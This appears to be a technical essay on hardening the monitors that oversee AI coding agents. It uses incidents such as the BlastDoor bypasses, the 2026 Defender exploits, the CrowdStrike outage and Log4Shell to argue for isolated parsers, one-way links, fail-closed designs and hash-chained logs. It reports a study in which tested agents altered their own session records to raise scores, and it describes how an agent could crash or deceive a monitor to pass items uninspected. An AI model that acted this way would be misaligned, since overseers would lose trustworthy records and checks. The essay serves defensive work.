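Apple also slowed repeated attack attempts. Some attacks have to guess where data sits in a phone's memory, and each wrong guess crashes the service. iOS now doubles the wait before restarting the service after each crash, up to about 20 minutes. Google's Project Zero, quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *iMessage’s BlastDoor Sandbox*, estimated that an attack that had taken a few minutes would now take between several hours and half a day. A monitor could use the same method to slow an agent that keeps submitting files that crash the monitor's parser.

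Within a year, Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, found an attack that got past BlastDoor, as SecurityWeek reported. The victim did not have to click on anything. Beer and Groß (2021) found that iMessage still processed some images in a different service, outside BlastDoor, so that animated pictures would loop. The attackers targeted a parser that Apple had left outside the sandbox. Apple moved this image processing into BlastDoor in iOS 15.

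A second attack, in 2023, used a memory corruption flaw in an image library. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer (2025) concluded from captured files and crash records that the image was going through the BlastDoor sandbox and that the attackers' code was written to run there. Other researchers had guessed that the attackers had again found a parser outside the sandbox. Apple's Swift code had passed the image to the flawed library. Citizen Lab reported that the full attack could take over an iPhone with the latest software, so the sandbox alone was not enough protection.

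Beer later received records from phones that attackers had targeted in November 2023, two months after Apple's patch. Two of these records were strong evidence that the image could also reach the faulty library through the messaging app itself, outside BlastDoor, the sandbox Apple had built specifically for iMessage three years earlier.

BlastDoor may still have been worthwhile. Some of Beer's crash records came from failed attempts, and nobody has published a count of the attacks BlastDoor stopped. But a laboratory that sandboxes its main unpacker should also search for smaller programs that open the same files, such as one that draws thumbnails for the reviewer.

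### Rendering a document to pixels

Isolation limits what a hostile file can do while a parser reads it. If the parser then passes the same file to the next program, that program faces the same danger. Conversion avoids this by passing on a new file in a much simpler format.

Dangerzone applies this idea to documents. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Dangerzone*, the program accepts more than 20 file types. Inside a sandbox without network access, it converts the document to PDF if necessary, then turns each page into a list of colour values. Outside the sandbox, it builds a new PDF from those values. It can also recognise the words and add them as searchable text. In Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Making electronic documents safer to work with*, Dangerzone's creator, Micah Lee, compared the process to printing a document and scanning it back in.

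Dangerzone's developers assume that a determined attacker will find a flaw in the software that opens the document. Such an attacker could control everything the sandbox sends out, so the protection depends on the format of those colour values. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch is 1,240 pixels wide and 1,754 pixels high. With one byte each for red, green and blue, it takes exactly

1,240 × 1,754 × 3 = 6,524,880 bytes.

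The receiving program can be very short. It reads the width and height, rejects the page if either is above a fixed maximum, and checks that exactly width × height × 3 bytes have arrived. Every byte from 0 to 255 is a valid colour value, so there is nothing else to check. The original PDF could have contained fonts, scripts, compressed images and other files, each needing its own parser.

Chromium uses the same technique for pictures and calls it normalization. A sandboxed process decodes a complicated PNG file and sends plain pixels to a more privileged process. Some risk remains in the code that carries the message between the processes, but that code is small and easy to fuzz. Chromium's developers note that formats this simple are rare and that anyone who uses one has to accept its limits.

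Conversion differs from sanitisation, in which a program deletes the dangerous parts of a file and leaves the rest as intact as possible. GCSB (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, rates sanitisation as less secure than conversion in its manual for government agencies. Shostack (2026), in *Validate, Don't Sanitize*, argues that sanitisation is almost always a mistake, because a program has to parse invalid data before it can repair it. The repair may also undo an earlier check. For instance, if a program removes every slash from a file name and then decodes the name, any encoded slash becomes a real one. The flaw in Libraesva's mail gateway was in the step that removed active code from attachments.

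Shostack's objection also applies to the first half of conversion, because the converter has to read the hostile file. Dangerzone therefore runs that half in a sandbox and accepts only pixels from it.

### Transformation, one-way transfer and verification

Governments face a larger version of this problem when they bring files from the internet into secret networks. The NCSC published a pattern for safely importing data that combines conversion with control over which direction data can travel. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, from the file-conversion software vendor Glasswall, outlines the pattern.

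On the less trusted side, software converts a complex file into a simple one, which then crosses a one-way link. On the other side, a verifier checks whether the file follows the format (its syntax) and whether its values make sense (its semantics). For example, the date 2026-02-31 has correct syntax but makes no sense, because February never has 31 days.

The transformer runs complicated code on hostile input, so an attacker may well take it over and make it send something other than a valid file in the simple format. The verifier is meant to catch this, and it can be small because it has to parse only that format. The one-way link prevents a compromised transformer from receiving instructions or secrets from the protected side. It also blocks feedback about which files the verifier rejected, since that would help an attacker improve the next attempt.

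A data diode enforces one-way transfer in hardware, so a software flaw can't reverse the flow. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a version that also removes the network headers and builds new ones, so an attacker can't use malformed network traffic to attack the receiving computer. Glasswall sells this kind of equipment, so its descriptions are useful for understanding the design but are weak evidence of how well it works.

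Cross domain solutions are already used for monitoring. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021) gives the example of a central audit or monitoring system that collects data from several networks with different classifications. An AI laboratory could similarly use a one-way link to send records from its agents' machines to the monitor. Verdicts would need a separate path, which could be restricted to the permitted labels.

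Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC will retire its import pattern in favour of new ones. These will sit within a framework that treats the whole route as a pipeline that gradually builds confidence in the data. The framework's introduction, NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), warns against expecting a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk. The guidance is meant for organisations whose attackers can obtain zero-days and combine several attacks. A laboratory that fears its own agent's hacking skills should plan for that kind of attacker.

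### Delay, lost evidence and false results

Isolation takes time, but an AI monitor can usually take longer than an antivirus program can. Suppose that starting a disposable machine and converting one archive takes five seconds, and that agents submit 10,000 archives a day. That is about 14 hours of work, so one converter could keep up if the archives arrived evenly. With 100,000 archives a day, the laboratory would need six. A five-second wait hardly matters for a task that took an agent an hour. It would matter if the monitor had to approve each of 200 commands before it ran, because the waits would add almost 17 minutes. But short commands can go through a strict recognizer like the one for the log record earlier, so they don't each need a disposable machine.

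Lost evidence is a more serious problem for a monitor. Dangerzone discards scripts and metadata by design, because a journalist only wants to read the document safely. A monitor also needs to check what was discarded. If an agent hides a macro in a spreadsheet, a picture of the spreadsheet shows only the table of numbers, so a monitor that receives only the picture has no evidence of the macro.

Conversion can also introduce errors. Software that recognises text in images may confuse the digit 1 with the letter l, and a single wrong character can change what a program does, so source code should stay as text. GCSB observes that some formats gain nothing from conversion, such as XML, a text format for structured data.

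One advantage of converting documents to pixels is that it removes text a person would never see, such as white letters on a white page, where someone might hide an instruction for a language model. A visible instruction survives the conversion, so the model still needs the limits described in the previous section.

An isolated parser's output also remains untrustworthy, because neither a sandbox nor a simple format can stop a compromised parser from returning false results. An attacker who takes over Defender's content process might be unable to touch the rest of the computer, but could still report that a hostile file is clean. An attacker who takes over a document converter could send a valid picture of a page that was never in the document.

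### Keeping the original and reading a copy

A laboratory can deal with much of the lost evidence and many of the false results by keeping two copies of everything the agent submits. The monitor stores the original unopened and analyses only a simpler copy. For example, the hypothetical coding agent might submit an archive containing source code, a PDF report and a spreadsheet with a macro.

1. The collector saves the archive's bytes under a number that it chooses itself, so the agent's file name plays no part in where the archive goes. It also calculates a fingerprint, a short value that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the archive.
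2. A new disposable machine receives another copy of the bytes. It has no network access, no passwords and no other agent's files. It unpacks the archive and converts the source code to plain text, the PDF to pixels, and the spreadsheet to a plain table of values and formulas. It also lists what it left out, including the macro.
3. The disposable machine sends the simple copy over a one-way link, and its host then deletes it.
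4. A recognizer checks the simple copy against a strict format. If the check fails, or if nothing arrives within a time limit, the monitor marks the item "unreadable" and holds it.
5. The language model reads the simple copy and returns a label, and the dispatcher acts on it.

The original is "unread" in the sense that no program with lasting access to anything valuable parses it. Calculating its fingerprint does not require parsing. The Chromium project gives SHA-256, a common fingerprint function, as an example of code that is less likely to have an exploitable flaw, because it performs the same steps whatever values it reads.

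After the monitor approves an item, the laboratory has to decide which copy to use. Suppose a malicious PDF takes over the converter and makes it send the monitor a picture of a harmless report. The deception works if the laboratory then opens the original PDF, but a new PDF built from the picture would contain only the harmless report. In general, a compromised converter can produce only simple copies that the agent could have submitted openly, and the monitor examines them in the same way. This argument holds only if each converter handles a single item and has no access to secrets. Otherwise, it could tamper with another agent's work or leak secrets through the copy.

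| Part of the archive | What the monitor reads | What conversion removes | What the laboratory uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Plain text | Nothing; the recognizer rejects forbidden characters | The same text |
| PDF report | Pixels, and text recognised from them | Scripts, links and metadata | A PDF rebuilt from the pixels |
| Spreadsheet | A table of values and formulas | Macros, charts and formatting | A rebuilt spreadsheet without macros |
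| Compiled program | No simple copy shows what it does | – | A program built from the approved source code |

Using the simple copy also avoids a parser differential between the monitor and the next program, but some work will not fit this design. If the agent was asked to write a macro, a spreadsheet without it is useless. The laboratory could ask the agent to submit the macro as source code, which the monitor can read as text, and have its own software insert it into the rebuilt spreadsheet. Where no such substitute exists, somebody has to examine the original in another disposable machine before anyone uses it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) similarly advises that files that fail their checks during a manual import stay in quarantine until someone has reviewed them and decided whether to release them.

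The list of omitted parts helps the monitor notice a macro that doesn't belong in the original, but the list comes from the converter and may be false. A laboratory could check some of these lists by running a second converter, built on different libraries, on a random sample of originals. If only one converter lists a macro, the item deserves a closer look.

If someone discovers a flaw in the converter, the laboratory can repair it, convert the stored originals again and compare the results with what the monitor read at the time. Some differences will come from the repair itself, but others may reveal files that exploited the flaw. Storage would not be a serious obstacle. Attackers went unnoticed in Barracuda's gateways for about seven months, and keeping originals for that long would take roughly 1.5 terabytes, assuming 10,000 archives a week at an average of 5 megabytes each.

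## Limiting a monitor's privileges and planning for its failure

A monitor's verdict has no effect until the dispatcher acts on it. Antivirus products delete infected files, restore files they removed by mistake and stop programs. A monitor for AI agents may block a code change or end a task. Both need permission to change things that belong to other people. An attacker who can influence what the monitor changes can use that permission without taking control of the monitor.

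The monitor is then a confused deputy, like a caretaker who has a key to every office and returns stray boxes to the room written on the label. An employee can get a box into the director's locked office just by writing that room number on it.

### The 2026 flaws in Microsoft Defender

Between April and September 2026, one researcher, using names including Nightmare Eclipse, published exploits for at least seven flaws in Microsoft Defender without waiting for Microsoft to fix them.

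The first flaw, BlueHammer, became public on 3 April. Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress saw an attempt to exploit it on 10 April, which Defender blocked. Microsoft released a patch on 14 April. The flaw's public record, GCVE's *Microsoft Defender Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026), says access control was not fine-grained enough, which let an ordinary user gain higher privileges. CISA added BlueHammer to its list of exploited flaws on 22 April.

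RedSun and UnDefend followed on 16 April, and Huntress saw an intruder use both the same day. RedSun was a flaw in Defender's clean-up code. As TechSpot describes it, Defender could under certain conditions write a suspicious file back to its original location. It used its own high privileges and did not properly check where that location now led, so an ordinary user could make it overwrite system files. *Dangerous “RedSun” zero-day vulnerability discovered in Microsoft Defender*, a notice from Azerbaijan's government response team, calls this a logic flaw, so memory safety would not have prevented it.

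UnDefend stopped Defender from receiving new signatures, the descriptions it uses to recognise malware, but gave an attacker no extra privileges. The security company Vectra, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), pointed out that an intruder could combine the two kinds of flaw, first gaining full control and then blocking Defender's updates so that it became less able to detect later activity.

RoguePlanet, published on 9 June, was a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on the order of two operations. It also gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Microsoft patched it in July; Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft’s patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026) dates the patch to 8 July and SecurityWeek's *New ‘ShieldCrash’ Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026) to 19 July. The researcher bypassed that patch in August with ShieldBreak, then released ShieldCrash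 to show that the patch for ShieldBreak was incomplete too.

| Flaw | Published | Effect | Latest reported status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BlueHammer | 3 April | Higher privileges | Patch on 14 April |
| RedSun | 16 April | Higher privileges, through clean-up | Patch in May |
| UnDefend | 16 April | No new signatures | Patch in May |
| RoguePlanet | 9 June | Higher privileges | Patch in July |
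| ShieldBreak | August | Higher privileges | Patch on 3 September |
| ShieldCrash | 8 September | Access to any file; full control, according to the researcher | No patch in reports from early September |
| BigDiskBuster | 19 September | No new signatures or program updates | No patch by 22 September |

The last entry comes from The Hacker News' *Researcher Drops BigDiskBuster Zero-Day PoC That Blocks Microsoft Defender Updates* (2026), which adds that no independent researcher had confirmed the exploit. The security company Cyderes (2026) reports that RoguePlanet, ShieldBreak and ShieldCrash all target Defender's scanning engine but work differently. Ensar Seker, security chief at SOCRadar, told SecurityWeek that the repeated bypasses suggest Microsoft may need to redesign this part of Defender.

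The sandbox that Microsoft built for Defender in 2018 confines the process that parses files, but not the service that removes or restores them, because that service must be able to change almost any file on the computer. Even a perfect sandbox around the parser would therefore not have prevented RedSun. The sandbox is still useful against other flaws, because it is meant to contain attacks such as remote code execution in the scanning engine. Cybersecurity Help's *Microsoft rolls out out-of-band security patches to fix two Defender zero-days* reports that Microsoft's May updates also fixed a flaw of that kind.

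Nightmare Eclipse also released exploits for products from CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Avast. Cyderes (2026) reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed that three of the exploits worked. By 4 September, only Kaspersky had reported a fix, and nobody had confirmed any real attacks using the exploits.

The Defender flaws that raise privileges are only useful to someone who can already run programs on the computer. In the case Huntress investigated, the intruder seems to have got in through the organisation's remote-access system. A coding agent doesn't need to break in, because running programs is part of its job. If a laboratory installs a powerful monitor on the agent's machine, the agent starts in the same position as the intruder after the break-in. Running the monitor on another machine and leaving only a small recorder on the agent's machine is safer.

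### Narrower powers for the dispatcher

A laboratory can also give the monitoring system fewer privileges for an attacker to misuse. The dispatcher in the earlier design only needs to let an item through, hold it or page someone, and none of these requires general permission to change files.

| Power | Possible misuse | Narrower version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete an item | Destroying evidence or another agent's work | Hold the item; a separate program deletes it after a fixed period |
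| Restore an item | Overwriting a protected file | Copy it into a new, empty folder |
| End a task | Stopping other agents' work | End only the task that produced the item |
| Page staff | Flooding them with alerts | Combine repeated alerts about one task |
| Install updates | Replacing the monitor's code | A separate updater that accepts only signed packages |

Holding an item is safer than deleting it because a person can reverse a mistaken hold. The storage scheme in the previous section also helps because the collector assigns each item a number and files it under that number. The dispatcher can then act on item 48,213, for example, without handling a file name or folder that the agent supplied, and the agent has no label to rewrite.

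These limits are a drawback when speed matters. Anthropic's real-time detector ends a task as soon as a model tries to break out of a test environment, when holding the finished work would come too late. A laboratory that needs the power to stop tasks immediately can give it to a small, separate program that accepts only a task number and can only stop that task. A false alarm would still waste the agent's work, but it could not damage anything else.

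### Load statistics, watchdogs and backup recording

A monitor with few powers can still fail. Paxson described three classes of attack on monitors. Two of them, overload and crashes, stop a monitor from working, and he built defences against both into Bro.

Bro produced statistics at an interval the operator chose, which the site's script could use to decide that the monitor was falling behind. They gave the number of packets received, the number lost because the packet filter ran out of space, and the number lost because the operating system had not collected them from the network hardware in time (Paxson, 1997, *Overload attacks*).

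Paxson also considered load shedding, in which an overloaded monitor deliberately ignores some of its input. It might stop capturing web traffic, for example, which made up much of the total. But an attacker who knew this could overload the monitor and then attack uninspected through web traffic. Skipping items at random avoids this predictable gap. If the monitor inspects a random 80% of items, a harmful item has a 20% chance of escaping inspection. An AI laboratory can do better by slowing the agents down until the monitor catches up, which Paxson could not do with internet traffic.

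Bro's main defence against getting stuck was a watchdog timer. In Paxson's *Crash attacks* (1997), the timer goes off every *T* seconds and checks whether Bro is still processing the same packet as at the previous check. If so, the watchdog logs the problem, saves a copy of Bro's memory for later study and shuts Bro down. Detecting a jam takes two checks, one to record the packet and another to find Bro still processing it. A jam therefore lasts between *T* and 2*T* seconds, depending on how soon the first check comes. A packet that takes less than *T* seconds to process never triggers the watchdog.

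Shutting down a stuck monitor would be a poor defence by itself. The script that ran Bro also detected when Bro stopped unexpectedly, and started a simple program that recorded the same traffic to disk. An intruder who crashed Bro could avoid real-time detection but would still leave a record to examine afterwards. The recorder parsed the traffic less deeply than Bro did, so a packet that crashed Bro would be less likely to crash the recorder.

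Paxson acknowledged a gap between the crash and the start of the recording. An attacker who could predict that gap could act during it without being recorded, though this would be hard without knowing exactly how the site had set up its system. An AI laboratory can close the gap by recording first, as in the design from the previous section, where the collector saves every original before any parser opens it. A crash in a later stage then loses nothing that has already arrived.

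Storage can run out too. Paxson observed that Bro might keep sending real-time alerts after its disk filled, losing only the archive. An AI monitor should probably hold new work instead, because if it kept approving items without saving the originals, nobody could go back to them after discovering a flaw.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A monitor can also fail because its maker makes a mistake. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches computers for signs of intrusion, and part of it runs in the Windows kernel. On 19 July 2024, a routine update to its detection rules crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

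CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a type of detection rule that was defined with 21 input values, although the code in Falcon supplied only 20. The company had added this type in February to detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The mismatch did no harm at first because every rule of this type accepted any value in the twenty-first position, so Falcon never read that value. CrowdStrike's tests also used rules like that.

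One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July required a specific twenty-first value. When Falcon tried to read that value, it went past the end of its list of values and crashed. Since this code ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too. The program CrowdStrike used to check new rules before release also assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing at every startup before they could receive the fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July.

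The error resembles the malformed log record in the LangSec section, which declared more characters than it contained, but this input came from a trusted source. CrowdStrike added a build-time check that the two numbers match, and another check that stops Falcon from reading past the end of the list. It also began to release rule updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. If CrowdStrike had sent the July update to 1% of the affected machines first and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

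When a laboratory installs a new monitor model, edits the model's instructions or updates a parser, it can run the new version of the monitor on a few days of stored originals and compare its verdicts with the old version's before giving it any authority. This test would catch an update that crashes on ordinary work, but it could miss a fault like CrowdStrike's if nothing in the stored work exercised the faulty code. The laboratory should therefore also deploy the new version to a small share of its agents before the rest.

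Security vendors run software in the kernel so that it can start early, monitor most of what happens on the computer and resist attempts to switch it off. After the outage, Microsoft advised vendors to keep only a small part of each product in the kernel. In June 2025 it announced a private preview of a Windows platform that lets antivirus and similar products run outside the kernel, as ordinary applications do. Microsoft also required the vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually while watching for problems.

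Moving a security product out of the kernel would keep a failure like Falcon's from crashing Windows. It would do less to stop an attacker from using the product's privileges. The Defender service that contained the RedSun flaw already ran outside the kernel, and an attacker could still use it to overwrite system files. Windows would also keep running after the security product crashed, possibly with nothing inspecting later activity.

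### Failing closed and failing open

When a check does not finish, a monitor that fails closed blocks the item, and one that fails open lets it through. Bro failed open because it watched only copies of the traffic, and the originals continued to their destination whatever happened to Bro.

Failing open, or letting items through when the monitor fails, is dangerous if the agent being monitored can cause the failure. Suppose a monitor inspects 50,000 items a day and crashes on 1 in 10,000. If it fails open, five items a day go through uninspected. The risk seems negligible if the crashes are accidental, since most work is harmless. But an agent that finds a way to crash the monitor can choose which item goes through, so the average crash rate no longer indicates the risk.

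If the same monitor fails closed, it holds those five items for a person to review, which takes 50 minutes at ten minutes each. If it crashed on 1 in 100 items, it would hold 500 a day, and reviewing them would take more than 83 hours, which is full-time work for over ten people. Staff under that pressure would probably start approving items unread, or persuade the laboratory to let through items that cause crashes. A laboratory therefore has to make its parsers reliable before failing closed is practical.

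A reliable monitor also makes deliberate crashes easier to recognise. Suppose that 500 agents each submit 100 of the daily items, that crashes are independent accidents, and that the laboratory pauses any agent whose items cause three or more crashes in a day. The chance that an honest agent reaches three is

| Crash rate | Chance per agent per day | Honest agents paused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | About 7.9% | About 40 a day |
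| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 6 million | About one in 34 years |

At the lower rate, three crashes from one agent almost certainly have a common cause. The cause may be innocent, such as a tool that keeps producing the same unusual file, but somebody should investigate it. Real crashes are less independent than this calculation assumes, so innocent pauses would be more common than the table shows.

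The monitor can shorten the review queue by retrying a failed item in a new disposable machine. A crash will probably not recur if a temporary shortage of memory caused it, but probably will if the file did. The monitor should retry only once, for the same reason that it should limit repeated requests to its language model.

A monitor can crash because of its own bug. In August 2026, a bug made Defender's scans crash on some computers. SC Media reports that administrators first suspected an infection, then found that they could reproduce the crash on other machines by starting a quick scan. Microsoft fixed the bug with a signature update. A laboratory can test for this kind of fault by giving its monitor a few items that it previously handled without crashing. If the monitor crashes on those too, the latest item probably didn't cause the crash.

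A complete outage is the hardest case for failing closed, because every item is held. Suppose the monitor is down for two hours while the agents keep working in their sandboxes. At 50,000 items a day, about 4,170 pile up. If the monitor can process 20% more than the normal flow once it is back, it clears the backlog at about 417 items an hour and needs ten hours to catch up. Managers will be tempted to switch the check off, especially if a deadline is near.

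A laboratory can reduce that temptation by deciding in advance which actions must wait for the monitor. During an outage, an agent can keep editing files in its own sandbox, because the monitor can inspect the result later and the laboratory can discard it. Merging code, sending data outside and using a password are hard or impossible to undo, so they should wait for the monitor's approval. Some agents can't safely pause, such as one in the middle of repairing a live service, so a person needs to be ready to take over from them.

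### Checking a monitor from outside

A watchdog detects when a monitor has stopped, but UnDefend left Defender running with outdated signatures. A monitor in that state can still pass all its own health checks and report that it is healthy. The Hacker News could not determine whether an update blocked by BigDiskBuster would trigger an automatic alert.

When Microsoft released the May patches, it advised customers to verify regularly that updates were arriving, Cyber Daily reported. TechRadar's *Microsoft confirms two major Defender security issues* also says that users should check their version numbers, even though the patches installed automatically. Checking the version number in Defender will reveal an ordinary failed update. But the number comes from the program being checked, and an intruder with full control of the computer could falsify it.

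A laboratory can get better evidence by comparing records from separate machines. If the collector stored 50,000 items yesterday and the dispatcher received 49,988 verdicts, 12 verdicts are missing, whatever the monitor reports about itself. The update server can also record which version each monitor downloaded, and a separate machine can raise an alarm when a monitor has gone too long without a download. A completed download does not prove that the monitor installed the update, so the laboratory can follow each update with a harmless test item that only the new version should flag.

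The laboratory can also use test items to check whether the monitor still judges accurately. Suppose a healthy monitor misses 5% of harmful items, and a faulty update makes it miss half. The laboratory mixes 20 staged harmful items into each day's work and investigates whenever the monitor misses five or more of them. A healthy monitor would trigger an investigation on about 0.26% of days, or roughly once a year. The faulty one would have a 99.4% chance of triggering one on the first day.

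The staged items have to resemble real work and change often, or a monitor could do well on them and badly on everything else. They also need a hidden mark in the laboratory's own records so that nobody merges one by accident. Even good staged items would not expose a compromised monitor that gave a false verdict on only one item. A second monitor, built with different parsers and a different model, could recheck a random sample of stored originals, but a 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including that item. The laboratory can improve the odds by always rechecking the items that would do the most damage if the first verdict were wrong, such as changes to the monitor's own code.

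## Protecting logs and the people who read them

Rechecking stored originals and comparing records from separate machines work only if the records are accurate. An attacker who alters the log can mislead everyone who consults it, including staff investigating an incident months later. The software that stores logs and the software that displays them to reviewers both process text that the agent wrote, and developers have made serious mistakes in both kinds.

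### A logging library that acted on what it recorded

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write logs. Volunteers maintain it, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a user's contribution that let Log4j look up values through a Java directory service. These lookups also worked inside log messages. If a program logged a stranger's text containing a lookup, Log4j could fetch code from a server the stranger controlled and run it. The flaw became known as Log4Shell.

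An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). Details appeared on the social network WeChat on 9 December, and the volunteers released a repaired version the next day, earlier than they had planned. Within five days, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw, though researchers' harmless scans were hard to tell from attacks. Researchers soon found more flaws in Log4j, and fixing them took three more releases.

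Finding every copy of Log4j was harder than fixing each one, because nobody had a list of the programs that contained it and ordinary scans often missed copies inside other software. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found less exploitation than many experts had predicted, but no organisation had complete figures.

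Log4j is written in a memory-safe language, and the lookup feature worked as its contributor intended. Log4j's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have found the flaw. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the risks of such lookups could have found it, but the volunteers had no resources for one in 2013. A laboratory can do that review for its own monitor by checking whether its logging library gives any text a special meaning, and switching off every feature that does. It can also block outgoing connections from the log store, which has no reason to contact an address that appears in a record. Many organisations blocked such connections when they could not upgrade Log4j immediately.

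### Forensic reports that a phone could alter

Cellebrite sells software for extracting evidence from phones. UFED copies a phone's data, and Physical Analyzer parses the copy so that an investigator can browse it. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021), by Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the messaging app Signal, reports that a file in any app on a phone could take over the computer that scanned it. The software parsed data from many apps without standard protections against exploits, and it included a video library from 2012 that lacked more than a hundred security updates.

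Marlinspike wrote that such a file could change the report on that phone, and every past and future report on the same computer, without causing a checksum failure. A checksum, like the collector's fingerprint of an archive, is meant to reveal later changes. It does not help if the attacker controls the computer that holds both the report and the checksum and can replace them together.

His published video showed a harmless message appearing on the examiner's screen. This demonstrated enough control of the computer to alter reports, but he did not show an altered report. Stanford CIS (2021) describes his post as apparent retaliation for Cellebrite's announcement that it could extract Signal data. It also argues that the flaws undermined the tools' purpose, which is to produce evidence that courts can rely on.

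Marlinspike offered to give Cellebrite the details if the company would tell the makers of the affected products about the flaws it used. Until Cellebrite had repaired everything, he thought the only complete remedy was to stop scanning phones. The disposable machines described earlier would limit this kind of damage, as long as the laboratory stores the reports elsewhere.

### A viewer that could start programs

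The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic pioneered, is a standard way for AI applications to communicate with outside tools. Developers use Anthropic's MCP Inspector to test these connections and view their traffic. The Inspector consists of a web page and a proxy, a helper program that can start other programs on the developer's computer.

Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who was sending it requests. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, explains that a malicious website could therefore send it commands through the developer's browser if the developer visited the site while the Inspector was running. The US government's vulnerability database lists the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 (NVD, *CVE-2025-49596 Detail*, 2025). One researcher reported the flaw to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, and Lumelsky's company, Oligo, reported it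 on 18 April. Version 0.14.1 requires a secret token for each session and rejects requests from unfamiliar websites.

Unlike that flaw, one that became public in September involved the traffic on display. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58444* (2025) describes how the Inspector could run script hidden in a web address that an untrusted server sent. Through the proxy, the script could then run commands on the developer's computer. Version 0.16.6 checks these addresses and stops the script from running.

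Both flaws were so serious because the Inspector could start programs as well as display traffic. A developer testing tools may need to start programs, but a reviewer reading a monitor's log does not.

### Safer ways to write, store and display records

A logger should write the agent's text to storage as raw bytes before any program interprets it, just as the collector stores each original archive unopened. The logger adds the record's number, time and length itself. A strict format like the one in the LangSec section then prevents a line break in the agent's text from starting a false record.

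The log should be on a machine that the agent cannot reach. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten agents tested sometimes altered session records within their reach, even without being asked, when doing so raised their scores. The researchers could detect the changes because they kept a separate log outside the agents' environment.

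They propose a similar arrangement for everyday use, in which a server outside the agent's computer sits between the agent's software and its language model. The server records every request and response before passing it on, and stops the exchange if it can't write the record. However, an agent could use another model without going through the server, and those exchanges wouldn't be recorded. The server also records the software's reports about tools without checking them, so a laboratory still needs the system-call records described earlier.

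Programs that write to the log should have append-only permission, which lets them add records but not change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the collector can then add false records but cannot rewrite earlier ones. The storage machine's administrator may still be able to override these permissions, so the laboratory also needs a way to detect changes.

The reviewer's screen should display the agent's output as inert text, which can still mislead the reviewer but cannot take over their computer. The screen should not load images, run scripts or make links clickable. It should show control characters as visible codes, because some display programs treat them as instructions to move the cursor or erase text. Google applied part of this rule when it stopped its AI log summaries from displaying working links.

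### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A hash function calculates a fingerprint, or hash, like the one that the collector takes of each archive. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

H is the hash function, || joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

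Suppose five records give the number of files an agent deleted in each of five tasks. A toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new number and keeps the last two digits, starting from a hash of 0. The hash for record 2 is 89, so record 3 gives 7 × 89 + 40 = 663, and its hash is 63. The last column shows the hashes after someone changes record 3 from 40 deleted files to 4.

| Record | Files deleted | Original hash | Hash if record 3 becomes 4 |
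| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 89 | 89 |
| 3 | 40 | 63 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 49 | 97 |
| 5 | 3 | 46 | 82 |

If the attacker changes only the record, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 27 where the log has 63. If the attacker also replaces 63 with 27, the mismatch moves to record 4. An attacker who can write to the whole log can also replace the last two hashes, leaving a consistent chain that ends in 82. The auditor can then detect the change only by comparing 82 with a copy of the original last hash, 46, kept on a machine the attacker can't change.

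Removing the last records is even easier. If an attacker deletes records 4 and 5, the other three still have their correct hashes of 12, 89 and 63, so every check within the log succeeds. An outside copy of the latest hash, 46, exposes this change too, because the shortened chain ends in 63.

The toy function is too weak for real use. For example, a record of 140 deleted files would produce the same hash as one of 40. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, and nobody has published two different inputs with the same hash.

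The outside copy must be recent because it does not cover records written after it. At 50,000 records a day, a laboratory that copies the latest hash once a minute leaves about 35 records exposed. Copying every 32-byte hash as soon as the logger calculates it would add up to only 1.6 megabytes a day. The hashes reveal that records are missing or altered, but restoring them requires a full second copy of the log.

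*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what AI agents may do. The system uses a chain like this and lets operators export the latest hash. The chain covers fingerprints of the records' contents instead of the contents, so operators can destroy old contents, for example to protect someone's privacy, and still verify the rest of the chain.

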